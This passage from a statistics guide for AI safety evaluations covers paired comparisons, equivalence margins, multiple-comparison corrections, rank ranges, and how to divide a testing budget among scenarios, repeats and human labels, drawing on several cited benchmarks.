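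The imaginary disagreements that the Bonett-Price interval adds matter most in small tests. If two models receive identical verdicts on 20 prompts, every difference is zero and the usual paired interval has zero width, which would imply that the models could never differ. For the same data, the Bonett-Price interval runs from −13 to 13 percentage points.

In simulations, Arawjo found that the Bonett-Price interval's coverage never fell below 90% for any combination of sample size and true rates. The May-Johnson interval was narrower and its coverage was closer to 95% on average, but its worst coverage was 80%. The percentile bootstrap did much worse, with average coverage of 63% for 15 pairs and 89% for 100. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. The Wilcoxon test was slightly more powerful on such data, but its results contradicted the Bonett-Price interval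 about three times as often as those of the mid-p test.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that normal-curve and bootstrap intervals for paired differences miss the true value too often in small samples. They propose a Bayesian method that estimates the two models' rates and the correlation between their verdicts. In Arawjo's comparison, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than this Bayesian one, which deteriorated above about 125 pairs. The Bonett-Price interval is also easy to calculate by hand, so it is the better default for a short list of prompts.

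If a report gives only the two rates, or the models answered different prompts, the results cannot be paired. In that case, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing samples from the two Beta posteriors and taking the middle 95% of the differences.

McNemar's test does not suit our data set. There is no natural way to pair individual conversations from models A and B that share a scenario and persona, and the test would treat the 200 pairs as independent even though they come from only ten scenarios. Taking the difference between the two models' averages in each scenario avoids both problems.

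### Five models on 24 scenarios

Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, used paired comparisons in a safety test. They gave five models 480 prompts (24 scenarios, each written in 20 ways) and measured how often a response disclosed restricted technical detail. They computed intervals with a cluster bootstrap of 10,000 resamples, keeping all 20 prompts from each scenario together.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 9.2% (3.1% to 16.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol had 21.5% (13.8% to 29.6%). These intervals overlap by about three points. The paired difference was −12.3 points (−21.0 to −2.9), with a p-value of 0.036 from a sign-flip test after correction for multiple comparisons. A reader who judged only by the overlap would have missed a difference that the paired analysis supports.

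Pairing narrowed the interval less here than in our invented data. The widths of the published intervals imply a correlation of only about 0.25 between the two models' scenario rates. An unpaired interval would have run from about −23 to −2. Claude's rate was highest in a subject area where GPT's was fairly low. The implied correlations for all ten pairs of models range from about 0.25 to 0.7, so a tester should not expect one as high as 0.93.

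Bootstrapping 24 scenarios gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow. The resampled scenarios vary around the average of the same 24, which shrinks the estimated variance to 23/24 of what it should be. The bootstrap also doesn't widen the interval for a small sample, as a t interval does by using a multiplier of 2.07 instead of 1.96. Together, these effects make the interval about 7% narrower than a t interval. In simulations of single averages of scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo found that percentile bootstrap intervals had average coverage of 86% with 15 observations and 90.5% with 30. Coverage is probably a little better for differences between models, which are usually more symmetric than single rates.

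In one of the ten comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 12.5 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The bootstrap interval, −24.0 to −0.4, excludes zero, but the p-value is 0.056. The correction for multiple comparisons did not cause this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the ten p-values by 10, the next by 9, and so on, and leaves the largest, here the Gemini–DeepSeek value, unchanged. A t interval calculated from the same data would run from about −25.2 to 0.2, which includes zero and so is consistent with a p-value above 0.05. For Claude and GPT, the t interval would be about −22 to −2.5, which excludes zero, so that finding does not depend on the type of interval.

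### No significant difference is not equal safety

A difference between two models can be non-significant because the models are alike or because the test is too small. If the correlation between models A and B had been 0.5, the interval for the difference would have included zero, so the difference would not have been significant. But the interval would also have extended to 25 points, so it would have been wrong to call the models equally safe.

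*A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists taking an interval that includes zero to mean "no effect" as a common misreading. In *How confidence intervals become confusion intervals*, McCormack, Vandermeer and Allan (2013) describe three medical controversies in which researchers drew opposite conclusions from very similar data, largely because they relied on whether a result was statistically significant.

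In a system card, Anthropic called a new model and an older one comparable overall on suicide and self-harm, with rates of appropriate behaviour of 60% (± 14%) and 54% (± 14%). If these are independent 95% intervals, the difference is 6 points with an interval from about −14 to 26, so the new model could be considerably better or worse. If both models faced the same scenarios, pairing the results by scenario might have narrowed this interval.

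To show that two models are about equally safe, testers first need to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test two hypotheses, that model B is worse than model A by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin, and claim equivalence only if they reject both. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

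Suppose the margin for models A and B is 5 points. The multiplier for a 90% interval with 9 degrees of freedom is 1.833, so the paired interval is 9 ± 6.1, or 2.9 to 15.1 points. Because this interval includes differences both below and well above the margin, the data show neither that the models are equivalent nor that the difference is large enough to matter.

Even two identical models would probably fail this equivalence test with ten scenarios. If the measured difference had been zero, with the same standard error, the 90% interval would have run from −6.1 to 6.1 points. Passing the test would require a standard error below 2.7 points.

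Developers releasing an update often need only a one-sided claim that the new version is not worse by more than the margin. If model B were the update, they could claim only that its rate is at most about 15 points higher, which is the upper end of the 90% interval.

Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it. The margin should also reflect how common and how serious the behaviour is. A margin of five percentage points might be tolerable for mild flattery at a rate of 15%, but for instructions that could cause a death, at a rate of 1%, it would allow the new model to fail up to six times as often as the old one.

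### The probability that model B is worse

A Bayesian analysis can estimate how likely it is that model B is worse, which is usually what readers want to know. Bowyer and colleagues give a simple method, which is to draw thousands of pairs of rates from the posterior distribution and calculate the share in which B's rate is higher. A p-value does not give this kind of probability, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the models are equal.

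The probability that model B has the higher flagged rate is about 99% if we use flat priors and treat all conversations as independent. Allowing for clustering but not pairing reduces it to about 82%. It is about 99% again if we use the ten paired differences and a flat prior on their average.

The same posterior gives a probability of about 87% that model B is worse by more than 5 points and about 13% that the two models are within 5 points of each other. A developer choosing between them can weigh these probabilities against cost and quality more easily than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant".

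The flat prior treats a 40-point difference as being as plausible as a 2-point difference. If B is a minor update of A, most people would expect a small difference, and a prior that reflects this would move the estimated difference towards zero. The probability is also based only on flags, so it does not account for the judge making different errors on the two models.

### Comparing many models

SIM-VAIL includes nine models, which form 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs. If all nine were equally safe and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false finding, an average of 1.8 pairs would appear significantly different. The comparisons are not independent, since each model takes part in eight of them. If the models' rates are equally precise, the chance of at least one false finding is about 57%.

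Holm's method keeps this chance at or below 5%. With 36 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014, and the next below 0.05/35. The procedure stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold and treats that one and all later ones as not significant. If models A and B were two of nine, their paired p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after the correction.

The exact sign-flip test needs at least eleven scenarios in this situation. Ten scenarios allow only 1,024 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This is above the first threshold for 36 pairs, so no difference between two models could be significant, however large.

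Arawjo tested eleven ways of handling p-values from many comparisons, including no correction, and recommends Shaffer's method for small tests. It improves on Holm's method by using the logical relations between hypotheses. If model A differs from model B, a third model cannot be equal to both, so fewer of the remaining null hypotheses can be true together and the correction can be milder. The Romano-Wolf method gains power by resampling, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share scenarios. Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 items because it is unstable in smaller samples.

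Confidence intervals need a correction too. Arawjo recommends the Šidák method, which sets each interval's confidence level at 0.95^(1/36), or 99.86%, so that there is a 95% chance that all 36 intervals contain their true differences. The paired interval for models A and B would then run from −6 to 24 points instead of from 1.5 to 16.5.

Testers who ask fewer questions need a smaller correction. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is worse than its predecessor needs one comparison and no correction. Comparing one new model with eight competitors requires a correction for eight pairs. But the developer must choose the comparisons before seeing the results. Picking the two models with the largest gap and testing only that pair still requires a correction for all 36 pairs, even if the report mentions only one.

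### How stable is a ranking?

A ranking does not show how close the models are, since fourth and fifth place may differ by half a point or by twenty points. A range of ranks for each model shows which positions the data support.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, calculated such ranges for eight models. Each of their 500 scenarios has three fixed user messages from someone who intends to treat a serious illness without a doctor. Their main measure, the collapse rate, is the share of conversations with a safe first answer in which a later answer gives unsafe guidance. They resampled the scenarios 5,000 times and ranked the models each time. Keeping all eight models' conversations from a scenario together preserves the pairing, so a scenario that is hard for every model changes all their rates at once.

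| Model | Collapse rate | Rank | 95% range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 24.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.5% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 4 | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70.9% | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.5% | 6 | 6 to 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.9% | 7 | 6 to 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2% | 8 | 8 |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 26 kept the same order in at least 95% of the resamples. The exceptions were the pair of GPT models and the pair of Llama and DeepSeek. The bootstrap is much more reliable with 500 scenarios than with 24. However, keeping the same order in 95% of resamples is a weaker standard than p < 0.05. It corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, because the other 5% all lie on one side. The count of 26 is also not corrected for the 28 comparisons.

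The rank ranges also depend on the chosen measure. The collapse rate leaves out conversations that began with an unsafe or partly unsafe answer, so each model's rate comes from a different subset of scenarios. Llama had 219 qualifying conversations and DeepSeek had 371. Llama ranks ahead of DeepSeek on the collapse rate, but a larger share of all its conversations contained an unsafe answer (90.6% against 86.6%). Llama gave unsafe first answers more than twice as often, and the collapse rate does not count these. Four of the 28 model pairs also changed order between the collapse rate and the rate of unsafe first answers.

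Test settings can change a model's collapse rate by more than any of these intervals suggest. In an earlier set of responses, which Jamil and Schmitt collected with less uniform settings, GPT-5.4's collapse rate was about 85%, level with DeepSeek's and nine points above Llama's. It fell to 67% after they standardised the settings and collected new responses. The interval around the new rate, 62.9% to 72.0%, does not account for the effect of settings because resampling scenarios captures only the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

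## How should a testing budget be spent?

Model A's testers ran 200 conversations and got a standard error of 5.6 points. Spreading those conversations over 100 scenarios would have reduced it to about 2.8 points. But realistic scenarios take time to write and human labels cost money, so testers have to divide their budget among scenarios, repeats and labels.

### More scenarios or more repeats?

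Suppose a test has k scenarios with m conversations each. Let B be the variance of the true rates between scenarios, and W the average variance of single conversations within a scenario. Then

variance of the rate = B/k + W/(k × m)

Adding scenarios reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the second. For model A, B is about 0.0265 and W about 0.104.

| Scenarios × conversations | Total | Standard error | 95% margin |
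|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 (actual test) | 200 | 5.6 points | ±12.7 |
| 10 × 40 | 400 | 5.4 points | ±12.2 |
| 10 × unlimited | – | 5.1 points | ±11.6 |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 4.3 points | ±9.0 |
| 100 × 2 | 200 | 2.8 points | ±5.6 |

Doubling the scenarios and halving the repeats would have gained 1.3 points with no extra conversations, while doubling the repeats alone would have gained 0.2 points and cost twice as much to run. These figures treat the four personas as fixed. With two conversations per scenario, testers can't run every persona in every scenario, but they can rotate the personas so that each is used in a quarter of the conversations.

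Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real tests. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls to add questions first and then wordings. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls.

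The best number of repeats depends on what a new scenario costs. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

m = √(W/B × cost of a scenario / cost of a conversation)

For model A, the best number of conversations per scenario is about twice the square root of the cost ratio, or 20 if a scenario costs as much as 100 conversations. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid about $541 for 17,800 short judged conversations, or 3 cents each. At that price, 20 conversations per scenario is best when a scenario costs $3. If an expert charges $50 per scenario, the best number is about 80, but using 80 instead of 20 lowers the standard error by only about 5% for the same money, and nearly all of the budget goes on scenarios either way.

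### What repeats are still for

Measuring the flag rate within one scenario requires repeating that scenario. Ten flags in 20 conversations on scenario 10 give a Wilson interval of 30% to 70%, whereas one flag in two conversations would give 9% to 91%. A developer who wants to know whether an update fixed scenario 10 therefore needs to repeat it many times.

Repeats also show how consistent a chatbot is. With one conversation per scenario, a chatbot that always fails in 15% of scenarios looks the same as one that fails 15% of the time in every scenario. The difference matters to users who ask again after a failure, because asking again never helps with the first chatbot but usually works with the second.

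If the claim covers only the tested scenarios, a few repeats can also narrow the interval. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely give different results, the unobserved runs would probably give the same results too. On recorded results, this method gave narrower intervals on average than 1,100 runs drawn at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. A claim about new scenarios doesn't need these second runs, because the spread between scenario results already includes the variation between repeats.

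Measuring rare failures takes very many repeats. If the true rate is p, a standard error of half that rate requires about 4/p independent conversations, which is 4,000 at 0.1% and 400,000 at 0.001%. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model to write more secure code. The original and retrained models typically produced no failures in 2,000 attempts each, and telling their rates apart took a few hundred thousand attempts.

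One shortcut reverses the effect of the training until the failure is common, measures its rate there, and extrapolates back. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needs the word-by-word probabilities from both versions of the model, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. It also estimates how often a known failure occurs on given prompts, so it is little help in estimating how many other situations cause that failure.

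### Giving some scenarios more conversations

Testers can also divide the conversations unevenly among scenarios. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) adapts this rule for unknown variances. For model A's ten scenarios, Neyman allocation would give most conversations to scenarios 7 to 10 and none to scenarios 1 to 3, where the judge flagged nothing. If the observed rates were the true ones, the standard error for these ten scenarios would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For new scenarios it would fall only from 5.6 to 5.5, because the rule leaves B/k unchanged.

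However, the observed rates are only estimates of the true ones. Scenario 1 could have a true rate of 14% and still produce no flags in 20 conversations, and the rule would then allocate no conversations to a scenario that matters. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. Testers who use the rule should give every scenario a minimum number of conversations.

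Another option is to divide the possible scenarios into groups, such as topics, and sample from every group. The gains are usually modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), sampling by group size reduced the mean squared error to about 91% of its value under plain random sampling, and a method guided by estimated variances reduced it to about 84%. These figures correspond to reductions of about 5% and 8% in the typical error.

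### How many scenarios does a comparison need?

In a paired comparison, let s be the standard deviation of the scenario differences and δ the smallest gap worth detecting. The average difference over k scenarios has a standard error of s/√k and is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To reach that threshold in 80% of tests (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So

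δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√k, or k = 7.85 × s²/δ²

For models A and B, s is 10.5 points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 35 scenarios, or 37 with the t distribution. With 20 conversations per scenario for each model, that is roughly 1,400 conversations in total. Detecting a 2.5-point gap would take four times as many.

With ten scenarios, the minimum detectable gap is about 10.5 points. If the true gap were the observed 9 points, a test of this size would detect it about two-thirds of the time.

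s also depends on the number of repeats, m. Miller splits s² into the variance of the true gap between scenarios, ω², and the noise from repeats, (W_A + W_B)/m. In our data the noise alone could explain s. If the true gap were the same in every scenario, about 750 conversations per model would be enough, however the testers divided them among scenarios. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of 10 points, the test would need 69 scenarios with 20 conversations each (1,380 per model) or 181 with five each (905 per model).

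Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because pairing removes much of the variation between scenarios.

### Showing that a rate is below 1%

By the rule of three, an upper limit of 1% requires about 300 independent scenarios with no flags (the exact number is 299). One conversation per scenario is enough, and testers then don't have to assume how similar repeated conversations are. If they assume model A's intraclass correlation of 0.2, 72 scenarios with 20 unflagged conversations each would also be enough, but that takes 1,440 conversations. A single flag raises the requirement from 299 scenarios to 473.

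Even a fairly safe chatbot will often fail this test. With a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it would get through 299 scenarios without a flag only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time. The judge makes passing even harder, because at a specificity of 95% it would wrongly flag about 15 of 299 acceptable conversations. Human raters would have to review every flag, and the limit would still have to allow for the bad conversations that the judge missed.

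### Generated scenarios and near-duplicates

Language models can write hundreds of scenarios cheaply. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns a description of a behaviour into scenarios, simulates the conversations and judges them. Building tests for four behaviours took a few days. The tool's "diversity" setting controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each.

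Altered versions add little if they fail together. Suppose model A's testers expand their ten scenarios to 100 by writing nine variants of each, and 80% of the variance between scenarios comes from the original idea and 20% from the variant. With two conversations per variant, the standard error is

√(0.0212/10 + 0.0053/100 + 0.104/200) = 5.2 points

This standard error is only slightly smaller than the 5.6 points from ten scenarios, and much larger than the 2.8 points that 100 unrelated scenarios would give. Even if half the variance came from the variants, the standard error would be 4.4 points.

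Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied in a similar way across variants and across plain repeats. They varied little when the scenario nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour, and most in between. This pattern suggests that a variant often works like another repeat, though it doesn't measure the correlation directly.

Rewording scenarios is still a good way to search for failures, as long as the interval treats all rewordings of a scenario as one cluster. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), whether a model refused depended on the phrasing for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of harmful requests. One phrasing revealed on average only 53% of the unsafe behaviour that five revealed together.

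Unnoticed duplicates make intervals too narrow. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of 200 questions were redundant and concluded that an interval treating all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That factor is right if the testers keep one question from each group of duplicates. If they average all 200, the largest groups, with 12, nine and seven versions of a question, count too heavily. The factor would then be about 1.56 if the versions always gave the same result, and the 200 questions would provide only as much information as 82 independent ones.

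Models that generate scenarios tend to repeat themselves even without copying. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes this to their lack of memory between batches, so they return to the same likely ideas. A higher temperature varies the words but does not control which ideas appear. Switching models may not help much either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models on open-ended requests and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average.

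Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity, though not all, comes from answering the same request. They also found that prompting reliably increased variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that model-written stories were more alike than human ones and that negative prompting did little to change this. The kind of prompting probably matters, so testers should check the variety of their own scenarios.

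A common check is to measure how similar the scenario texts are. *NexForge* (2026) reports no near-duplicates among 5,600 generated scenarios, but it used the same language model for this check as for the filter that had already removed near-duplicates. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.66 between generated scenarios from the same sector and 0.39 between sectors. Such scenarios may need clustering by sector, because the interval depends on whether a chatbot's failures are correlated. Similar wording only suggests that they are, but a small pilot with several scenarios per sector would measure the correlation directly.

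Testers probably gain more from adding different kinds of scenario than from changing the details of existing ones. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven faults in an airline customer-service agent. A set of 30 routine scenarios detected none of them. Sets of the same size that also included edge cases and awkward but legitimate requests detected one of the faults in 5 of 20 random draws. The evidence is exploratory, and the effect of adding personas was unclear.

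Generated scenarios also need checking, which offsets some of the savings from generating them. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every machine-generated scenario before the test. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 of 960 scenarios, taking the first ten in each risk category from the filter's output. A random sample would have given better evidence about the other 800.

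### Paying for human labels

Additional human labels help more when the test has more scenarios. Suppose human raters label 40 of model A's 200 conversations, chosen at random, and the judge is wrong on three of them, as in the earlier example. Correcting the rate with prediction-powered inference gives a standard error of about 6.8 points with ten scenarios and 4.8 points with 100. Another 25 labels would reduce these to about 6.3 and 3.9 points.

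*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for splitting the budget between scenarios and labels, which is that the labels' share of the variance should equal their share of the budget. With 100 scenarios and 40 labels, the labels cause about two thirds of the variance. If the scenarios cost $300 and the labels $200, labels take only 40% of the budget, so the next dollar should go on labels. In the paper's experiments, where a stronger model supplied the reference labels, the best share of responses to label was about 17%, but only 5% were labelled.

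Using a judge does not always reduce the number of labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared labelling answers directly with using the labels to calibrate a judge. Even with unlimited free judgements, calibration needed fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as labelling the answers directly.

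Choi and colleagues also show that larger groups should get more labels. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was and simulated labeling 200 of them. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. Equal allocation was worse than ignoring the groups, which would have given an error of about 2.8 points.

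### Fixing the plan before the results

Choices made after seeing the results can bias a rate by more than its standard error. Model A's rate was 11% with the most lenient of four user models and 16% on average across the four, so a developer could choose to report the lower figure. Rerunning the same ten scenarios five times and reporting the lowest rate would understate the rate by about 2.7 points on average. Messing notes a documented case in which a company privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score.

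Stopping a test as soon as the difference is significant makes a false finding more likely. If testers check after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scenarios, the chance of one rises from 5% to about 14%.

Before the first run, testers should write down the unit (response or conversation), the scenarios, the personas, the number of repeats, the user model, the judge, the interval method and the main comparison. They can still run other analyses afterwards if they label them as exploratory.

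Yadav did this, using a plan that required the overall pass rate to drop by more than ten points, with an interval excluding zero. One fault removed the agent's tool for cancelling bookings. The three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and had previously passed all failed, but overall passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50. Only a later exploratory analysis of the affected tasks showed the damage, and reruns suggested that two of the three original passes had been luck. A safety plan should name in advance any scenarios whose results matter on their own and give them enough repeats.

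### A reporting statement for model A

A report should give the number of clusters next to the number of conversations, as Miller recommends, and state which sources of variation its interval leaves out. On the coding-agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing recalculated the intervals to include variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, and they then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

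For model A, a short statement could read:

The judge flagged 30 of model A's 200 conversations (15%, 95% interval 6% to 32%). The test ran each combination of 10 scenarios and 4 personas 5 times, and the judge gave one verdict per conversation. The flags per scenario were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 out of 20. The Wilson interval uses an effective sample size of 30 to account for clustering by scenario. It applies to further scenarios of the same kind, in which a user presses for bad advice, with the same personas, simulated user and judge. It does not cover the choice of personas and simulated user, judge errors, bias from hand-picking the scenarios, or differences between simulated and real users.
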